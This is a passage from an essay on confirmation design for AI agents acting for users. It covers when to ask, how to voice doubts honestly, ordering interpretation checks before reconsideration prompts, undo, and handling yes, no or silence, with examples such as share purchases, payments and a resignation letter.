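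The agent should ask once and accept the answer. In the "masterpiece" joke, asking again only gets a firmer yes. Microsoft advises against repeating a warning about the same condition, though it allows for "progressive escalation" when a program must repeat one. If only the user is at risk, the agent has good reason to ask again when a new fact comes up, but not when it merely dislikes the answer.

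The agent also shouldn't ask why, because the Northwind user, unlike a doctor prescribing antibiotics, doesn't have to explain the decision to anyone. The agent can offer to talk it through, as long as the user can place the order without accepting the offer.

### Doubt presented as confusion

An agent that understands the instruction but has doubts about it would mislead the user by asking, "Sorry, did you mean all £40,000?" The question implies that the agent is unsure of the amount, when the agent is actually worried about the deposit.

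One defence of phrasing reluctance as a request for confirmation is that people often do it without anyone feeling deceived. Kendrick describes a student, Kelly, who asks her friend Heather to come and work with her on campus on Saturday. Heather answers, "What, on Saturday?" Kelly hears the reluctance and, instead of confirming the day, says "I think you should".

But people don't always notice when a question signals disagreement. In another of Kendrick's recordings, James remarks that things were much easier with a certain housemate in the room. Kerry says "What?", and James takes the question at face value and repeats himself more clearly. This did no harm, because Kerry then told him she disagreed. But an agent that asks about the amount and gets a "yes" will place the order without giving its real view.

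Users who learn from this habit that "Did you mean both accounts?" is sometimes a criticism will also start to read disapproval into genuine checks, and may change their instructions to please the agent. The agent can be open about its doubt and still be polite, for example by saying, "I've got the amount. I'm only mentioning the deposit in case it slipped your mind."

### Which question comes first

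The agent should check what the user meant before asking whether they really want it, because nobody can reconsider a choice until it is clear what the choice is. If the agent asks "Do you still want to do this?" when "this" could mean a trade in one account or in two, it may apply the answer to a trade the user didn't have in mind.

This order can waste a few seconds of the user's time, because someone who would have dropped the idea when reminded of the deposit has to answer a question about accounts first. But the reminder may turn out to be irrelevant once the agent knows which account they meant.

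The timing of the two questions can also differ. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, recommends letting the agent do as much safe work as it can and asking for confirmation immediately before the risky step. That timing suits a reconsideration prompt because the agent will know the price and any fees by then. An interpretation check should often come sooner. If the agent spends an hour preparing to sell from the wrong account, a check just before the sale can still prevent the mistake, but the preparation will have been wasted.

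The agent can ask both questions in one message if the user can answer them separately and the fact it wants to mention applies under every likely reading of the request. For example, if Northwind's auditor has just resigned, the news matters whichever account the money comes from, so the agent can write, "Northwind's auditor resigned this morning. If you still want the shares, should I sell from both accounts or only the joint one?" The user can choose the accounts or call off the trade, and either answer is clear.

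In its current guidance, OpenAI similarly advises developers to group approvals for risky actions that are well defined and about to happen, but not to include future steps that are still unclear.

### Four requests

Each of the merged prompts below sounds reasonable, and the user could honestly answer "yes" to any of them.

| Instruction | Merged prompt | What "yes" leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
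| "Sell my index fund and put everything into Northwind" | "Are you sure you want to put everything into Northwind?" | Which account, whether the cash is included, and whether the user has the deposit in mind |
| "Send Priya the £5,000" | "£5,000 is a lot of money. Send it to Priya?" | Which Priya, which bank account, and whether the user knows that the bank details have changed |
| "Delete my old audiobook account" | "This can't be undone. Continue?" | Whether the agent has the right account, and whether the user knows what they will lose with it |
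| "Send Dana my resignation letter" | "This is a big step. Do you want to send it?" | Which draft, when to send it, and whether the user knows what the leaving date will cost |

For Northwind, the agent should first ask, "From both accounts, or only the joint one? And does 'everything' include your cash savings?" If the user replies "both, but leave the cash", the agent can send the message about the deposit. If they then say "I know, buy it", the agent should buy the shares and report the price, without saying it hopes the purchase works out.

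A user wants to lend £5,000 to a friend called Priya and has two contacts with that name. The agent can find out which one by asking, "Priya Nair or Priya Shah?" Suppose it is Priya Nair, and her email this morning gave a different account number from the one the user paid in May. The agent could say, "These aren't the bank details you used in May. Fraudsters who get into someone's email often send new ones, so you may want to phone her first. Should I pay the new account, pay the old one, or wait?" These options let the user correct the account without calling off the payment. If the details hadn't changed, the agent would have no reason to raise any doubt, because whether to lend a friend £5,000 is the user's decision.

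For the audiobook request, the agent can use one message to check which account the user meant and whether they really want to delete it. The user has a current account and one they last opened in 2022, so there is little doubt about which is old. The agent could write, "I'll delete the account under your university address. That also deletes the 31 audiobooks you bought there, and the shop can't restore them." The buttons could be "Delete account and audiobooks", "Keep it" and "I meant the other account".

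The shop's website may well show its own warning about the audiobooks, but the agent, not the user, will read it. OpenAI's guidance lets users approve some things in advance, including accepting "are you sure?" warnings from other companies' websites. This saves the user a lot of pointless clicking, but an agent could also click past the only mention of the audiobooks. The agent should therefore pass on any fact in such a warning that the user may not know.

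Before sending the resignation letter, the agent should preview the action by saying, "I'll send the draft dated 3 March, which gives 28 March as your last day, to Dana only, now." If the agent has also seen that the user's contract pays the annual bonus only to people still employed on 31 March, it should add, "Leaving on the 28th would mean losing this year's bonus. Should I send it as written, change the date, or hold it?" Otherwise, the preview is enough, because people who have drafted and dated a resignation letter already know that it's a big step.

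### When to act without asking

Suppose the user says, "Move last week's receipts into my tax folder." There is only one tax folder, and anyone can move the files back. The agent should move them and report, "I moved 14 receipts to Tax 2026", with an Undo button. This request belongs in the "act" row of the earlier table because its meaning is clear and there is no reason to doubt the user's choice.

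Aza Raskin argues in List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* that people get so used to closing a window and clicking OK that the two become one gesture, and that a louder warning only makes them want to get rid of it faster. He also doubts that typing is a good safeguard. The game Guild Wars made players type a character's name before deleting it, which he thinks made them concentrate on typing instead of on whether they wanted to lose the character. He draws on experience and gives no measurements, and the hospital trial found that typing a patient's details did prevent errors. Typing may have helped the clinicians because it tested whether they had the right patient, whereas in Guild Wars it was meant to make players think again.

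Undo can't replace every question, because nobody can unsend a letter that its recipient has read. It also works only if the user notices that something is wrong. Microsoft warns that people need to see the result of an action as well as be able to reverse it, so "Done" is a poor report. "I moved 14 receipts to Tax 2026" lets a user who expected three receipts see the problem.

Acting without asking also makes users less likely to turn off the questions that matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes people who turned off approval altogether because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. Someone who turns off approval to avoid questions about receipts won't be asked about the audiobooks either.

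### After yes, no and silence

A "yes" covers only the action the agent described. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact details the person reviewed, and their design requires another check if those details change. So if the user approves buying £40,000 of Northwind and the agent then finds that it can't buy without paying a £600 fee, it needs to check with them again. If the user answers "yes" to "both accounts or only the joint one?", the agent can't tell which they want and should ask again in simpler words. That doesn't break the rule about asking once, because the user hasn't made the choice yet.

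If the user answers "no" to an interpretation check, the agent should correct the plan and carry on, but the user may not say the word "no". *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* describes a spoken railway information system that misheard a caller and asked, "Do you want to travel from Milano to Arona?" The caller replied, "From Milano to Roma." Italian callers very often corrected the system by repeating themselves more loudly. An agent should therefore treat a repeated instruction as a sign that it has misunderstood, and compare the two versions before asking anything else.

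After a "no" to a reconsideration prompt, the agent should stop without asking whether the user is sure about cancelling. OpenAI tells developers to make clear what did and didn't run, which matters when a task has several steps. "I haven't sold the fund or bought any shares" is clearer than "Cancelled". If part of the task has already happened, the agent should say so and offer to reverse it where it can. When the agent can't tell whether "no" means "you have it wrong" or "I've changed my mind", it can ask, "Should I change the order or drop it?"

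The agent shouldn't treat silence as consent, because the user may be asleep or may not have seen the message. While it waits for an answer about a share purchase, for example, it can finish any safe work, keep the order ready and perhaps send one reminder. It shouldn't announce that it will buy the shares in ten minutes if the user doesn't object, unless the user has already agreed to that arrangement. If an action takes little money or effort to reverse, though, the agent can act on the most likely reading of the request and explain what it did.

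Waiting can also hurt the user, so the agent should mention any deadline when it asks: "The market closes at 4:30. If I don't hear from you, I won't place the order today." If the user replies "yes" the next morning, after the price has risen 12%, the agent should give them the new price before it buys.
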